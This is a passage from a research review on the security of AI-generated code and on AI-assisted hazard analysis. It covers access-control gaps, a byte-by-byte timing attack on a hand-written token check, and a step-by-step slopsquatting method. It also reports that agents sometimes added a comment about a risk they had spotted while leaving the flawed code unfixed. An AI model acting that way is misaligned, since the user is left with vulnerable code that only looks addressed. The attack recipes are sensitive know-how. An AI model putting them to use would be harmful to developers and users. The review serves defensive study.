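Researchers collected 30 real access flaws that maintainers had since repaired. The scanners CodeQL and Semgrep found none of them, and an AI agent with no set procedure found three. The same model found 19 when the researchers' software made it work through the routes one at a time and infer what each should allow, though a second AI review confirmed only 51% of everything it reported. Access checks can also be present but ineffective, and *Suspected Until Inspected* warns that a model can mistake code that merely looks like a check for one that works.

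The program's architecture affects how likely such a gap is in the first place. Suppose that each of 220 routes needs its own ownership check, and that an agent forgets 1% of them. The chance that at least one is missing is:

1 − 0.99²²⁰ ≈ 89%

If every request for data passes through one shared function that returns only the user's own records, the access check has to be correct in only one place. A mistake there would expose every user's records, but a reviewer would know where to look. An agent chooses whether to use such a function when it lays out the project, and that choice isn't visible in any single line of code.

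### Why it is also hard to repair

Replacing an unsafe database command usually changes a line or two and leaves the program's behaviour alone. A new access check changes who can do what. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, describe the problem by comparing the intended policy with what the code does:

too open = requests that the policy forbids but the code allows

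too strict = requests that the policy allows but the code refuses

A repair has to block every request that exploits the flaw without blocking any legitimate request that worked before. The policy on which requests to allow is rarely written down, so whoever makes the repair has to reconstruct it from code that may be spread over many files.

Liu and colleagues tested current models on 46 real access flaws. The models repaired 38% on average in a single attempt. Claude Code, the better of two agents, repaired 79%. Someone had already found and described each flaw, so the figures don't measure the harder task of noticing them.

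Some of the damage is beyond repair. In November 2025, an access flaw in OpenReview, a site that handles peer review for scientific conferences, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions. According to Duarte and colleagues, people used the data to harass reviewers and offer them bribes. The organisers restored earlier scores and reassigned submissions, but they could not make anyone anonymous again. (Nothing suggests that an AI assistant wrote the faulty code.)

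### A library or the agent's own code

When a framework doesn't handle a task, an agent can install a package for it or write the code itself. In the 12 sessions, Claude Code tended to install packages, while Codex tended to use what the programming language already includes. For passwords, Claude Code always installed a bcrypt library. Codex used built-in functions for PBKDF2 and scrypt, two other slow hashing methods. The built-in functions are also a sound choice, since specialists wrote and tested them too.

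After a user logs in, the server issues a login token that identifies the user, and the browser sends it back with every request. The server signs the token with a secret key so that users can't alter it. Claude Code used an established library to handle these tokens in all six of its sessions, while Codex wrote the token code from scratch in two of its six.

One of those two versions, in Python, compared signatures with "==", the ordinary test for equality. When a token arrives, the server computes the correct signature and compares it with the one in the token. An ordinary comparison can stop at the first byte that differs, so a signature with a correct first byte takes very slightly longer to fail. An attacker who wants to forge an administrator's token could exploit this as follows:

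1. The attacker writes a token that names the administrator and attaches a made-up signature.
2. They send it with each of the 256 possible values for the first byte and measure how long each refusal takes.
3. They keep the slowest value and do the same for the next byte.

A signature of this type has 32 bytes. Guessing it all at once could take 256³² attempts, a number with 78 digits, but guessing it one byte at a time takes at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 different guesses.

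The attacker would have to repeat each guess many times, because random network delays are far larger than the difference in timing. Ong and Vikati consider the attack difficult over a network, and they did not try it. A simple remedy is Python's hmac.compare_digest function, which is designed to take the same time wherever the mismatch is. Codex's other handwritten version, in JavaScript, used the equivalent function.

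They also criticise the Python version for not checking the token field that names the signing method, because an attacker could write "none" there. That is dangerous only if the code uses this field to choose how to verify the token. Code that always computes the same kind of signature would reject the forgery. A reviewer has to work through questions like this for every piece of handwritten security code, whereas many people have already reviewed a popular library.

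Every package a project uses adds people whose mistakes or stolen passwords can harm the project. On 31 March 2026, an attacker took over the account of the lead maintainer of axios, a JavaScript package with about 83 million downloads a week, and published two versions containing software for controlling other people's computers. A security company flagged both versions within six minutes.

The risk grows with the number of packages a project uses, including those that other packages depend on. If each package had a 0.1% chance of being hijacked in a given year (an invented figure), a project with ten packages would have about a 1% chance of at least one hijacking, and a project with 300 would have about a 26% chance. Custom code may well be safer for a small job such as reading a date, but an established library is usually safer for login tokens and encryption, where mistakes are easy to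 make and hard to notice.

### Packages that do not exist

Assistants sometimes name a package that nobody has ever published. Anyone can then publish one under that name, an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, and Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, describe how it works:

1. The attacker asks a model many ordinary programming questions and collects the package names in its answers.
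2. They look for names that are missing from the registry, the public site from which developers install packages.
3. They upload a harmful package under one of those names. The main Python and JavaScript registries, PyPI and npm, require little more than an email address and do not review first uploads.
4. A developer later asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package, which can run the attacker's code straight away.

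The attack depends on models repeating the package names they invent, and they often do. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the questions and never came back for 39%.

They tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. Churilov put the same questions to five newer ones in April 2026. The share of package names that did not exist was:

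| Model | Tested by | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Spracklen and colleagues | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | Spracklen and colleagues | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | Spracklen and colleagues | 5.8% |
| Open models, average | Spracklen and colleagues | 21.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Churilov | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Churilov | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Churilov | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | Churilov | 4.8% |
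| GPT-5.4-mini | Churilov | 5.0% |

The best models seem to have improved little in two years, while leading open models have caught up with them. This comparison is rough because the older study also asked models to list the packages a program needed, while the newer one counted only those in the answers themselves. Small models that people run on their own computers remain much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) found that about 25% of the Python package names from eight models, some very small, were invented.

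All five newer models invented the same 104 names, so a malicious package uploaded under one of them could reach users of several companies' assistants. But attackers have made little use of this so far. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 (about 1%) appeared on a registry within roughly six months. At least one of these packages contained malware. Others may have come from researchers or from people who chose the name by coincidence. Models also still suggested at least 23 names of malicious packages that the registries had already removed.

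An agent normally gets an error when it tries to install a nonexistent package, which protects the developer until someone registers the name. Meanwhile, instructions written for agents can spread the name. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* (Eriksen) traces "react-codeshift", apparently a blend of the real packages jscodeshift and react-codemod, to a batch of AI-written instruction files from October 2025. By January 2026, 237 GitHub projects contained the name, mostly because people had copied those files.

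Eriksen registered the name with an empty package before an attacker could. After the first day, when automatic scanners download every new package, it still got one to four downloads a day. Eriksen attributes these to agents following the instructions, though download counts can't prove it.

Checking that a package exists is not enough. Raj and Sahu (2026) tested locally run models in *Names Can Hurt* and found that half of the suspicious package names were already on PyPI as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects.

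### Real packages, old versions

A real package can still be a poor choice if the agent picks an old version, because later versions often fix known flaws. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 tasks that called for a package without mentioning one. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 39%.

How often the agents chose outdated versions differed sharply by ecosystem. Neither agent chose an outdated version in any npm or PyPI run, mostly because they used install commands that look up the latest one. GitHub Actions has no such command, so the agents wrote the version from memory, and it was outdated in all 30 runs of each agent. A typical choice was version 4 of a component that had reached version 7. Without GitHub Actions, the average rates of outdated versions fall to 10% for Opus and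 22% for DeepSeek.

An outdated package version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and some choices were deliberate, for example to suit an old version of a programming language. The newest version isn't always the safest either. An agent that installed the latest axios at the wrong moment on 31 March would have fetched malware.

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks and asked them to write a version number next to each package without looking anything up. Depending on the model, 37–56% of tasks involved at least one version with a known vulnerability. The models also tended to pick the same versions. For the popular package `requests`, 75% of the version numbers were 2.31.0, so a flaw in that release would affect a large share of the programs.

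These percentages probably overstate the problem. The researchers used only packages with at least one known flaw, past or present. When a model gave no version, they counted it as choosing the latest release. That rule probably explains why the most common vulnerable version was Django 6.0.1, which is newer than most of the models' training data. A program that includes a vulnerable package may also never use the flawed part.

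The rate is much lower in real projects. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar et al., 2026) examined pull requests from 2,807 popular GitHub projects. Of the packages that agents added or updated, 2.46% had a vulnerability that was already public, compared with 1.64% for people. In 87% of the agents' cases, a patched version was available at the time. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that agents choose worse.

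Agents also keep vulnerable package versions that a project already lists. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) set up projects whose package lists named a version with a published vulnerability. The agents installed it in all 270 runs. They were following the project's instructions, so one bad choice can persist through many later sessions.

The agents' vulnerable choices were also harder to fix. Singla and colleagues found that 37% of them required upgrading to a new major version, compared with 13% of people's vulnerable choices. A new major version often changes how a package works, so the developer may have to rewrite the code that depends on it.

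## What makes AI-assisted code more secure?

Asking a current coding agent for specific protections takes very little effort and reduces the security problems that scanners find in a new application. Scanner feedback and repeated revision sometimes help too. Most remedies have side effects, such as extra dependencies or code that no longer works. Researchers have done much less testing of measures aimed at developers, such as warnings.

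### One paragraph of security requirements

For *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) wrote descriptions of 100 web applications, from a page that greets visitors by name to systems with several user roles. Claude Code (Opus 4.8) and Codex (GPT-5.5) each built every application twice, making 400 in total. They built each one once from the description alone and once with an added fixed paragraph that asked for prepared statements, bcrypt or Argon2 for passwords, security headers, safe cookie settings and several other protections.

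The same set of scanners then checked the applications. They reported about 20 findings per application without the paragraph and about 13 with it. After adjusting for the agent, the language and the complexity of the application, the rate ratio was:

findings with the paragraph / findings without it ≈ 0.65 (95% interval 0.60 to 0.71)

The paragraph cut findings by about a third and worked about equally well with both agents. The reduction was around 40% in simpler applications and 26–30% in more complex ones, though the evidence for that difference is weak.

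High-severity findings nevertheless rose from 301 to 398. In the code that the agents wrote themselves, they fell from 103 to 54. But the number of high-severity advisories, which are published warnings about known flaws in packages, rose from 198 to 344, because the agents installed about twice as many packages. Andročec examined this in 86 pairs of JavaScript applications:

| Average | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph | Ratio |
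|---|---|---|---|
| Direct dependencies per application | 4.49 | 9.87 | 2.20 |
| High-severity advisories per application | 2.19 | 3.93 | 1.79 |
| High-severity advisories per dependency | 0.487 | 0.398 | 0.82 |

Dependencies grew faster than advisories, so the number of advisories per dependency fell. That rate gives more weight to applications with many dependencies. Averaging the applications' individual rates gives almost no change (0.366 without the paragraph and 0.371 with it). The paragraph led agents to install more packages, but not riskier ones on average. Applications still ended up with 79% more high-severity advisories.

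Some of the packages were unnecessary. Among paired JavaScript applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 95% of those built with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 45% of those built without it. The agents treated a requirement such as "secure session cookies" as a feature to build.

All the advisories from newly added packages came through bcrypt, sqlite3 and connect-sqlite3. The known flaws were in tools that these packages bring in to compile code during installation, so a visitor to the finished website may be unable to exploit them. The 12 applications that used only equivalents without such tools, such as bcryptjs, had no high-severity advisories, while the 67 that used at least one of the three packages had 5.1 on average. Andročec did not assign the libraries at random, and 12 applications is a small sample, but naming one of these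 equivalents in the request is an easy precaution.

### Why a scanner finding is not a vulnerability

Andročec did not confirm that an attacker could exploit any of the 6,721 findings. About 61% were low-severity or informational, and most of the reduction was in problems such as missing headers and cookie settings. The paragraph included explicit requests for these protections, so the experiment partly measures whether agents follow instructions.

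Scanners also make mistakes. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), people judged 61% of a set of AI-written code samples to be secure. Results from the scanner Semgrep matched their judgments on 65% of the samples, and results from CodeQL matched on 61%. Labeling every sample secure would also have matched on 61%.

The difference between Andročec's two groups is more reliable than the absolute numbers, because the same scanners checked both groups. But it doesn't measure how many successful attacks the paragraph would prevent.

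### Mixed results from other prompts

Other tests of security prompts have found smaller effects or none. *An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Generated Code Security Across Prompting Methods* (Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on 200 tasks in each of four languages. None of the prompts significantly reduced the number of vulnerable programs or the number of flaws relative to the amount of code.

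One of the prompts listed weaknesses relevant to the task. With it, total security issues rose from about 200 to about 260, but the models also wrote 19% more code, so the rate rose only slightly, from about 1.6 to 1.8 issues per thousand lines. The prompts mainly changed which types of weakness appeared. By contrast, *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a 94.5% reduction from another prompt by Kharma and colleagues, which included guidance on how to avoid each weakness and was tested on a set of short coding requests.

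In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) found that a general reminder to follow security best practices clearly helped only the three reasoning models they tried, which work through a problem in writing before answering. With every model, naming the exact flaws the tests would look for produced the most programs that were both secure and working, but it generally reduced the number that worked at all.

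In *Broken by Default*, which used older models, explicit security instructions cut the average vulnerability rate only from 64.8% to 60.8%. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a report from the security consultancy IOActive, found that these instructions helped Anthropic's models more than OpenAI's and made code from four of five open models less secure.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark in which agents add features to existing projects. In a revised version of the paper, an agent given a general security reminder produced secure, working code for only 11.8% of 186 tasks. Telling the agent which flaw to avoid raised this to only 15.1%, or about six more tasks.

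Differences in the tasks may explain much of this disagreement. Andročec's agents built whole applications from scratch, so the paragraph could influence settings that a single function doesn't have. In an existing project, earlier developers have already chosen many of those settings, and the agent has to get the logic of one feature right. Andročec's models were also newer than most of the others.

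### "Ready for production"

A prompt can make code more secure without mentioning security. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined 200 public web applications that agents had written almost entirely, and found 1,186 vulnerabilities. They selected 70 of these, recreated each project as it was before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked whether the flaw came back.

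They tested eight set-ups, each differing from the baseline by at most one change, and ran each three times per flaw. This made 1,680 runs, up from 360 in an earlier version of the paper.

| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw came back, of 210 |
|---|---|
| None | 54 (26%) |
| Said that the code should be ready for production | 23 (11%) |
| Gave the agent reusable security instructions | 25 (12%) |
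| Asked for well-structured code | 48 (23%) |
| Asked the agent to review its changes | 50 (24%) |
| Gave detailed technical instructions | 96 (46%) |
| Used a stronger model | 55 (26%) |
| Used a weaker model | 83 (40%) |

Asking for production-ready code probably discourages shortcuts that would be acceptable in a demo. One of the original applications "encrypted" login tokens with Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse, with a code comment that this was for a demo. Flaws of this kind came back in 12% of runs with the production prompt and 31% without it.

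Detailed technical instructions made the results much worse. Deng and colleagues' records suggest that agents given such instructions followed the request more literally and considered security less. The three runs on each flaw are not independent, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance, but the largest effects are hard to explain that way.

In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw came back, the agent had explicitly mentioned the risk. It often added a warning or comment instead of fixing the code.

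### Stricter code that fails its tests

Another approach is to give the agent only the security requirements that apply to its task. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) built software that matches the words of a task to entries in a security manual and passes the matching entries to the agent. On 59 Python tasks, the share of programs that passed every security test rose from 44% to 78%.

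Far fewer programs were both secure and working correctly. The number that passed every security and functional test rose from 12 to 18, which could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The number that passed all the functional tests fell from 25 to 20. With the requirements, 18 of 28 BaxBench applications were both secure and working, compared with 17 without them.

Some of the failures reflect the tests more than the code. One application required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1". Another would not start because the benchmark's secret key had only 11 characters. Developers might want both restrictions. Other applications had ordinary bugs, including a check that rejected every valid input. Farinha also wrote the manual, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

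### Sending scanner warnings back to the model

Scanners can also guide a model while it writes. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested this method:

1. Semgrep checks the code after each new line.
2. If it reports a problem, the software deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
3. The software adds the warning and a recommendation to the request, and the model continues from there.

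They compared it with repairing the finished program and with asking the model to criticise its own work without a scanner. The most capable of their three models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave these results on tasks that the researchers had chosen because scanners tend to flag the solutions:

| Method | Secure and working | Working | Text generated, relative to no method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 96.3% | 1× |
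| Scanner warnings during writing | 64.4% | 82.2% | 1.7× |
| Scanner-guided repair afterwards | 66.2% | 77.6% | 9.8× |
| Self-criticism without a scanner | 63.5% | 89.5% | 18.3× |

Much of the gain evidently doesn't require a scanner, although warnings given while the code is being written achieve it with far less text. A language model judged whether these programs were secure. Two human experts agreed with each other on only 66% of cases, and the model agreed with them on 85% of those.

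The two weaker models did not benefit significantly from any method. In a second benchmark, scanners flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs. A model gets no warning about the flaws that scanners miss, so giving it scanner warnings does little for omissions such as a missing login limit.

False alarms can also lead models to break working code. BaxBench requires each application to accept connections from other computers, which Semgrep reports as a risk. When Lunghi and colleagues passed on this warning, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, despite instructions to put the task first. The share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 66% to 48%.

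Scanner-guided methods also look more effective when the same scanners measure the result. They significantly increased the share of working programs without scanner warnings in all 12 comparisons, but independent checks confirmed a significant security gain in only two.

Giving the model the results of real attacks would avoid most false alarms, because a successful attack proves that the flaw exists. But someone has to write suitable attacks for each application. BaxBench includes such attacks, but Lunghi and colleagues, like Farinha, used them to score finished code, not to guide the model.

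### Does repeated revision help?

Asking a model to improve its own code can make the code either more secure or less secure. *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024) found that asking the model to criticize its code and then revise it was the most effective of the prompting techniques it compared. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), three rounds of revision raised the average share of secure programs from 70.7% to 79.4%. The first round accounted for six percentage points of that increase.

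*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports that repeated revision can make code less secure. In experiments with 96 series of revisions by GPT-4o, security got worse in 28.6% of cases even when the prompts asked the model to strengthen it. When making code faster or simpler, for example, a model may remove a check on users' input. The effect of self-criticism also depends on the model. In Lunghi and colleagues' tests, it helped DeepSeek, but one of the weaker models' share of secure, working programs fell from 35% to 26%.

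A simple formula shows how revision can help some code and harm other code. Let s be the share of programs that are secure, r the share of insecure programs that a round repairs and b the share of secure programs that it breaks:

next share = s × (1 − b) + (1 − s) × r

In a hypothetical example, if each round of asking an assistant for improvements repairs r = 20% of insecure programs and breaks b = 5% of secure ones, the share of secure programs eventually settles at r / (r + b) = 80%. A set that starts at 70% secure improves to 72.5% after one round, but a set that starts at 90% falls to 87.5%. Because a round can make code less secure, developers shouldn't keep asking for improvements without checking each version.

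More specific criticism may also make code more secure. In *Persistent Human Feedback*, code was secure in 64% of cases when the model's criticism named particular lines or functions, and in 56% when it was general. But the model may have written more specific criticism for easier tasks. Mousavi and colleagues' follow-up prompts also fixed some flaws and missed others.

### Frameworks and templates chosen in advance

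Before an agent starts, developers can make some protections the default by choosing a framework that includes them. In the comparison of FastAPI and Next.js, both agents did better with the framework that supplied more protections. Vero and colleagues also found large differences between frameworks, but the models' familiarity with the tools mattered too. Models wrote fewer working programs in less popular languages and more complex frameworks, and a larger share of the working ones had vulnerabilities. An obscure framework could therefore be a poor choice for an agent even if its protections are excellent.

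A company could go further and start every project from a template that already has login, access checks and security headers. Neither comparison tested this. A template should reduce omissions, but a mistake in it would spread to every project.

### Training models to write secure code

Model makers could reward secure code during training, so that developers wouldn't have to ask for it. Research on this approach is hard to interpret because, as Dai, Xu and Tao (2026) point out, most studies of methods for producing secure code test security and function separately, on different tasks. A method can then score well on security by producing code that does very little.

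Lunghi and colleagues found that PromSec, a method that uses a separately trained program to guide revisions, raised the share of programs judged safe from 48% to 69% with the smallest model, but only 1.4% of the programs worked.

*SecPI* (2026) trains reasoning models to consider security. The models did so badly on BaxBench that *SecPI* first trained them on 6,776 similar tasks, so that a change in security could be measured. Results after this extra training may not carry over to ordinary use.

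Commercial models may already be improving through training, but Veracode's tests can't show whether security training caused the recent rise in Claude's scores.

### Measures aimed at developers

Among measures aimed at developers rather than at the assistant, telling them that security matters has the best evidence. In Yardim and colleagues' experiment, it led freelancers to store passwords more securely. But secure password storage has a well-known solution, and the professionals in Mousavi and colleagues' study still submitted flawed code on harder tasks, even though they also knew that security counted.

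Developers may often not act on security warnings. When ChatGPT raised security on its own, they usually didn't ask a follow-up question, though some may have acted on the warning without replying. Naiakshina and colleagues tested interventions on developers, but only with a manipulated assistant, so their experiment can't show how much a warning would help in ordinary use.

Showing developers several alternatives might make them less likely to accept the first answer. Lee and colleagues' experiment with conflicting answers suggests this, but it did not involve secure coding.

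Required checks are still mostly a proposal. Deng and colleagues suggest preventing an agent from finishing a task while a risk it has identified remains, and having it check for exposed secrets and default passwords before release. They did not test either measure.

Evidence that security training helps is indirect and conflicting. In the Stanford experiment, participants who had taken a security class gave better answers, but specialists had no advantage in the experiment with the altered assistant. Neither experiment assigned people to training at random, and people who choose a security class may already be more careful.

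### What the evidence favours

1. Ask for specific protections when an agent starts a new application, and say that the code must be ready for production. There is strong evidence that this reduces scanner findings, and moderate evidence that it prevents real flaws.
2. Tell developers that security is part of the task. One experiment gives this moderate support, but only for password storage.
3. Choose a popular framework that supplies common protections by default. The support is moderate, because the comparisons did not isolate the cause.
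4. Name the libraries the agent should use, and check what it installs. The evidence that this avoids high-severity advisories is limited to a small, non-random comparison.
5. Use scanner warnings or one round of revision with a capable model, then test again that the program works. The evidence is mixed, and both methods can make code worse.
6. Add warnings, alternative solutions, required checks or security training. These are reasonable ideas, but there is little direct evidence that they make AI-assisted code more secure.

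## What does this imply for safety engineering done with AI?

Safety engineers use the same kind of assistant to write code for monitors and tests, list hazards, and draft arguments that a system is safe. The findings about coding apply most directly to writing that code. Researchers have separately tested models on hazard lists and safety arguments, and found that the results were plausible but had gaps and mistakes. Most of the evidence that an assistant might make safety engineers themselves overlook hazards still comes from research in coding and other fields.

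### Hazard analysis and the safety case

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) used a water heater as their example. In the simplest version, a controller reads a thermometer and switches a heater on or off to keep the water in a tank at a set temperature. The hazard is water leaving the tank at more than 90°C.

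Their method was Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands as well as broken parts. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe five steps. For the water heater, they might go like this:

1. Name the losses and hazards. Water above 90°C could scald someone.
2. Draw the control structure, which here consists of the controller, heater, tank and thermometer and the signals between them.
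3. Look for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that could lead to the hazard. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four cases to consider: the command is missing, is itself harmful, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts for the wrong duration. Here, the controller might leave the heater on too long.
4. Work out the causes. A thermometer stuck at 40°C would make the controller keep heating.
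5. Write safety requirements, such as a separate switch that cuts the power at 80°C.

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the safety case for this heater, engineers might claim that it won't scald anyone in a normal home, divide that claim by hazard, and support each part with evidence such as tests of the cut-off switch. A reason to doubt the argument is called a defeater. For example, the switch might be at the bottom of the tank, where the water is cooler.

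A hazard that nobody thought of won't appear in the safety case, so a reviewer will have nothing to look at, as with a missing limit on login attempts.

### What models find, get wrong and miss

Diemert and Weber asked ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of the heater in early 2023. They found something correct and useful in 64% of the answers and something incorrect in 59%. By word count, about 36% of the text was useful, 27% was wrong, and the rest was correct but not useful. The share of wrong text rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex, which was still far simpler than most real systems.

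One question was whether opening the inflow valve too early could overheat the water. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but wrongly added that the valve doesn't affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank. Incoming water can cool the tank, so an engineer who believed the explanation might overlook the danger of a valve that stays shut while the heater is on.

Qi and colleagues compared ChatGPT's analyses of an emergency braking system and an electricity management system with published analyses by experts. They considered ChatGPT too unreliable to use alone, but found that experts who consulted it repeatedly might do better than experts working alone. Prompts written specifically for STPA made the answers more relevant but less comprehensive.

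These were early models. A later study, *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), tested whether models could carry out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers ask how each part of an industrial process could deviate from its design. Only 19–37% of the models' scenarios were valid. The safeguards they suggested varied little and were mostly procedures for people to follow.

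The largest test of current models, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), concerns cars. The researchers collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects and tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. In every case, the car produces drive force that the driver didn't ask for. The models had to describe the danger and rate its severity (S), how often the situation arises (E) and how hard it is to avoid harm (C).

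ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, converts these ratings into a safety level from A to D, or into "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough. If none of the ratings is zero, the conversion amounts to a sum:

S + E + C = 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and 6 or less gives QM

In one case, a pedestrian or cyclist was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. Experts rated this S3, E4 and C1, which add up to 8, or level B. A model chose C3 instead of C1, which raised the level to D. That mistake would cause extra work, but underrating a danger is worse. When the models had three solved examples, they gave a QM rating to 14.9% of the cases that belonged in levels A to C. When the researchers also asked them to write out their reasoning, the figure rose to 41.0%.

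The best score for the safety level was 0.261, on a scale where 1 is perfect and every level counts equally. A simple set of fixed rules scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On the C rating alone, the rules scored higher than 13 of the 18.

Wu and colleagues conclude that models write plausible descriptions of hazards but rate risks badly. The models named the people at risk almost perfectly, but none scored above 0.20 out of 1 for matching the experts' account of how the accident happens. Flaws in the test may partly explain the low scores. In one example, the experts' answer mentions a downhill road that isn't in the paper's summary of the scenario.

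Because *SAFARI* tells the model what has gone wrong, it can't show how many hazards a model would miss in a new system. Diemert and Weber's questions have the same limitation. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), a review of the field, lists missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries, and weak safeguards as recurring problems. Missing rare hazards resembles the pattern in coding, where models tend to leave out protections that public code usually lacks.

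Reliably measuring how many hazards an analysis misses would require a complete list of them, which nobody has for a real system. Well-known examples can be used instead, but the models may have seen them in training. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) takes its test cases from a public handbook and acknowledges this possibility.

### Who makes the first list?

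Even an incomplete list of hazards can help if it includes some that the engineer would have missed. How much it helps depends on when the engineer reads it. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 70% of a system's hazards and a model finds 60%. If they work separately and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the hazards, so the merged list covers 88%.

Now suppose the engineer reads the model's list first, spends most of the time checking it, and finds only a tenth of the hazards it lacks. The combined list then covers 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 64% of the hazards, less than the 70% the engineer would have found alone. To match that 70%, the engineer would have to find a quarter of the hazards missing from the model's list.

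The first calculation is optimistic, because people and models may both miss the unusual hazards. Suppose the engineer, working separately, finds 90% of the hazards on the model's list but only 40% of the others. The engineer still finds 70% overall, but the merged list covers 76% of the hazards instead of 88%.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | – | 70% |
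| Separate lists, unrelated misses | 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 | 88% |
| Separate lists, related misses | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 | 76% |
| Model's list first | 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 | 64% |
| Engineer's list first, then the model adds to it | 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 83% |

The last row assumes that the engineer's misses are unrelated to the model's, and that the engineer accepts 70% of the model's valid additions. This arrangement can't do worse than the engineer alone, unless the engineer works less carefully because a model will check the work afterwards.

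*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) develops a similar model in more detail. It gives four reasons why an engineer who starts from an AI's list finds fewer of the hazards it missed: the list frames the problem, checking it takes most of their effort, engineers doubt findings that the AI doesn't share, and managers shorten the schedule. With Siddique's numbers, these effects leave the engineer with 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 10% of their normal ability to find what the AI missed. An engineer who would find 85% of the hazards alone ends up with 68% when starting from the AI's list.

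Siddique says that these numbers are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The comparison between arrangements is also uneven, because Siddique's 88% for independent work assumes three engineers, while the 68% assumes one. With one engineer, the formula for independent work gives 84%, less than the 85% that the engineer would find alone, which can't be right because merging two lists never removes a hazard.

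The best evidence for the effect comes from two experiments that did not involve hazard analysis. In Oh and colleagues' coding experiment, developers who got a complete answer at the start accepted far more insecure suggestions than those who usually had code in mind first. Siddique also cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on work beyond its abilities.

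There is also some evidence in the other direction. Diemert and Weber found that reading ChatGPT's explanations made them think critically and often led to ideas that weren't in its answers. But they were experienced analysts examining each answer for a study, with no product deadline.

Writing their own list of hazards before looking at the model's is therefore a sensible precaution for safety engineers. A trial could test this by randomly assigning engineers to see the model's list before or after writing their own, and counting the hazards each group adds.

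### Can a model write the safety case?

A good safety case takes a lot of work, so an assistant that drafts one is attractive. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that this works. They found 14 proposals for using language models to write safety arguments, suggest defeaters or translate claims into formal logic. Only eight included a study of how well the models did.

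Some of these studies tested models on the notation for safety arguments, which the models could have learned from online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce something people had written. In one of these, a model fully identified more than half of the defeaters in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But the examples came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating what it had seen. They were also small academic examples that left out much of what a real certification requires.

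Graydon and Lehman's main objection, which would apply even if models did well in such tests, is that the hard part of a safety case is thinking about the system. They doubt that automating the typing saves much. Supervising a model is also a different task from writing an argument, and nobody knows how well people do it. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing models with unaided people and with simpler aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

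Supporters have replied by proposing safeguards. Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, argues in response to the NASA report that models can draft these documents if they are limited to verifiable sources. That should reduce invented test results, but it won't reveal a hazard that the sources don't mention. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* recommends dividing the work into fixed stages with a human review at each. This makes the output easier to check, though reviewers still start from the model's suggestions.

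Others propose using models to examine arguments that people have written. Slides from a Software Certification Consortium meeting (2025) point out that safety cases can be large, informal and full of errors, and that models can analyse them cheaply. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that models could make hazard analysis affordable for developers of ordinary AI products.

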